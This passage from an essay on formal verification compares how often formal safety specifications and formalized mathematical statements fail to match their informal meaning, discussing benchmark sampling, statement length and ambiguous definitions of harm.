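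Users can catch errors too. Richard Hill, who worked for a market research company, wrote in one of the 1979 letters that errors in specifications are much more serious than ordinary bugs and that neither testing nor proof can reveal them, but that users notice them very quickly. This is believable for business software, because people use it every day and complain when it does the wrong thing. But an error in a rule for a rare emergency may go unnoticed for years, until it leads to an accident.

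High stakes probably raise the catch rate for safety rules above that of neglected benchmarks, but there is no good evidence that they raise it to anything like the 90% in the invented example. Safety rules compare even less favorably with well-reviewed mathematics such as the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which had a million-dollar prize attached and which experts had been reading for years.

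### Benchmarks as a sample

An error rate measured on one collection is a lower bound for another only if the two are alike in whatever else affects the rate. An and colleagues measured rates from 4.8% to 60% on theorem benchmarks, so the bound depends on which benchmark is chosen. If it is ProofNet's 56%, more than half of reviewed safety properties should be unfaithful, which is hard to believe of properties as simple as "this program doesn't crash". If it is 4.8%, the claim is modest and may well be true.

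Benchmark statements are also an unusual sample, in ways that bias their error rates in opposite directions. They had little outside review, so they probably contain more errors than careful mathematicians would leave. But most of the problems, like most of the *Annals* theorems, are easy to state, which lowers the error rates. Patel and colleagues note that earlier work on measuring faithfulness focused on olympiad and undergraduate mathematics and did not cover definitions. A safety specification can consist largely of definitions, such as what counts as an injury or a valid password.

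A statement's length may affect its chance of error more than its subject does, because a longer statement gives its author more chances to make a mistake. In an invented model, each new definition that a statement needs has an independent 0.5% chance of being wrong. Among the August results that Kallel and El Louadi measured, one statement about Ramsey numbers needed 3 local definitions, the Connes statement 22 and one about spherical codes 60. The chances of at least one wrong definition would then be about 1.5%, 10% and 26%. All three statements are research mathematics, but their chances of error in this model differ as widely as those in the invented comparison between mathematics and safety.

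If this is roughly right, a fair comparison would match statements by length. It would compare the one-line no-crash property, together with its machine model, to a theorem that uses a large existing library, and the 26,000 trusted lines in the Signal proofs to the 5,600 essential lines for stating the classification of finite simple groups. The capture-the-flag study is a reason for caution, because it found no significant effect of length or nesting on how well people judged the rules. But its specifications had only 17 to 49 symbols, so the result may not hold for thousands of lines, and it tested how well people read specifications, not how well they write them.

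No study seems to have measured both fields with the same method. The capture-the-flag study and the count of mistakes in the *Annals* statements differ in the people involved, the notation, the length of the statements and the definition of an error, so they cannot show which field has the higher error rate.

### Rates that have no single value

All of this assumes that every formal statement is either faithful or unfaithful to its informal source. That fails for some pairs when the informal text is read without its context. Of 146 pairs of informal and formal statements, Feng and colleagues found that 12 were still clearly faithful without the context and 49 were clearly unfaithful. They call the other 85 "undecidable" because the informal text has two reasonable readings. For each of the 85, they wrote a new context that reversed the original verdict, so the same sentence and the same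 Lean code can be faithful in one context and unfaithful in another.

Without the context, the share of unfaithful pairs is at least 34% (49 of 146). It could be as high as 92% (134 of 146) if every undecidable case turned out to be unfaithful. Feng and colleagues selected the pairs to include many undecidable cases, so neither figure measures how common the problem is. In mathematics, though, the missing information usually exists. Someone can look up the page where Axler explains what F stands for, or write to the authors, narrowing the range to one number.

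There may be no text that settles what counts as harm. Two careful people can read everything a hospital has written about its aims and still disagree about whether a drug harms a patient whom another drug would have saved. If no fact settles the matter, the error rate for a definition of harm is undefined, so it cannot be above or below 5%.

The two rates can still be compared when the whole range lies on one side of the theorem rate. Suppose that among 100 formal definitions of harm, 10 are wrong on every reasonable reading, perhaps because of slips like the one in the speed requirement, and 30 more are wrong on only some readings. The error rate is then between 10% and 40%, which is entirely above the theorem rate of 5%. If only 2 were wrong on every reading, the range would be 2% to 32%, and whether the theorem rate was a lower bound would depend on whose reading people adopted.

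Specification writers can avoid the problem by choosing a reading and stating it, for instance that a hospital's rule covers only deaths the drug causes. There is then an error rate again, but for a narrower concept. A patient blinded by the drug would not count as harmed, and a reviewer comparing the formula with the stated reading would find nothing wrong.
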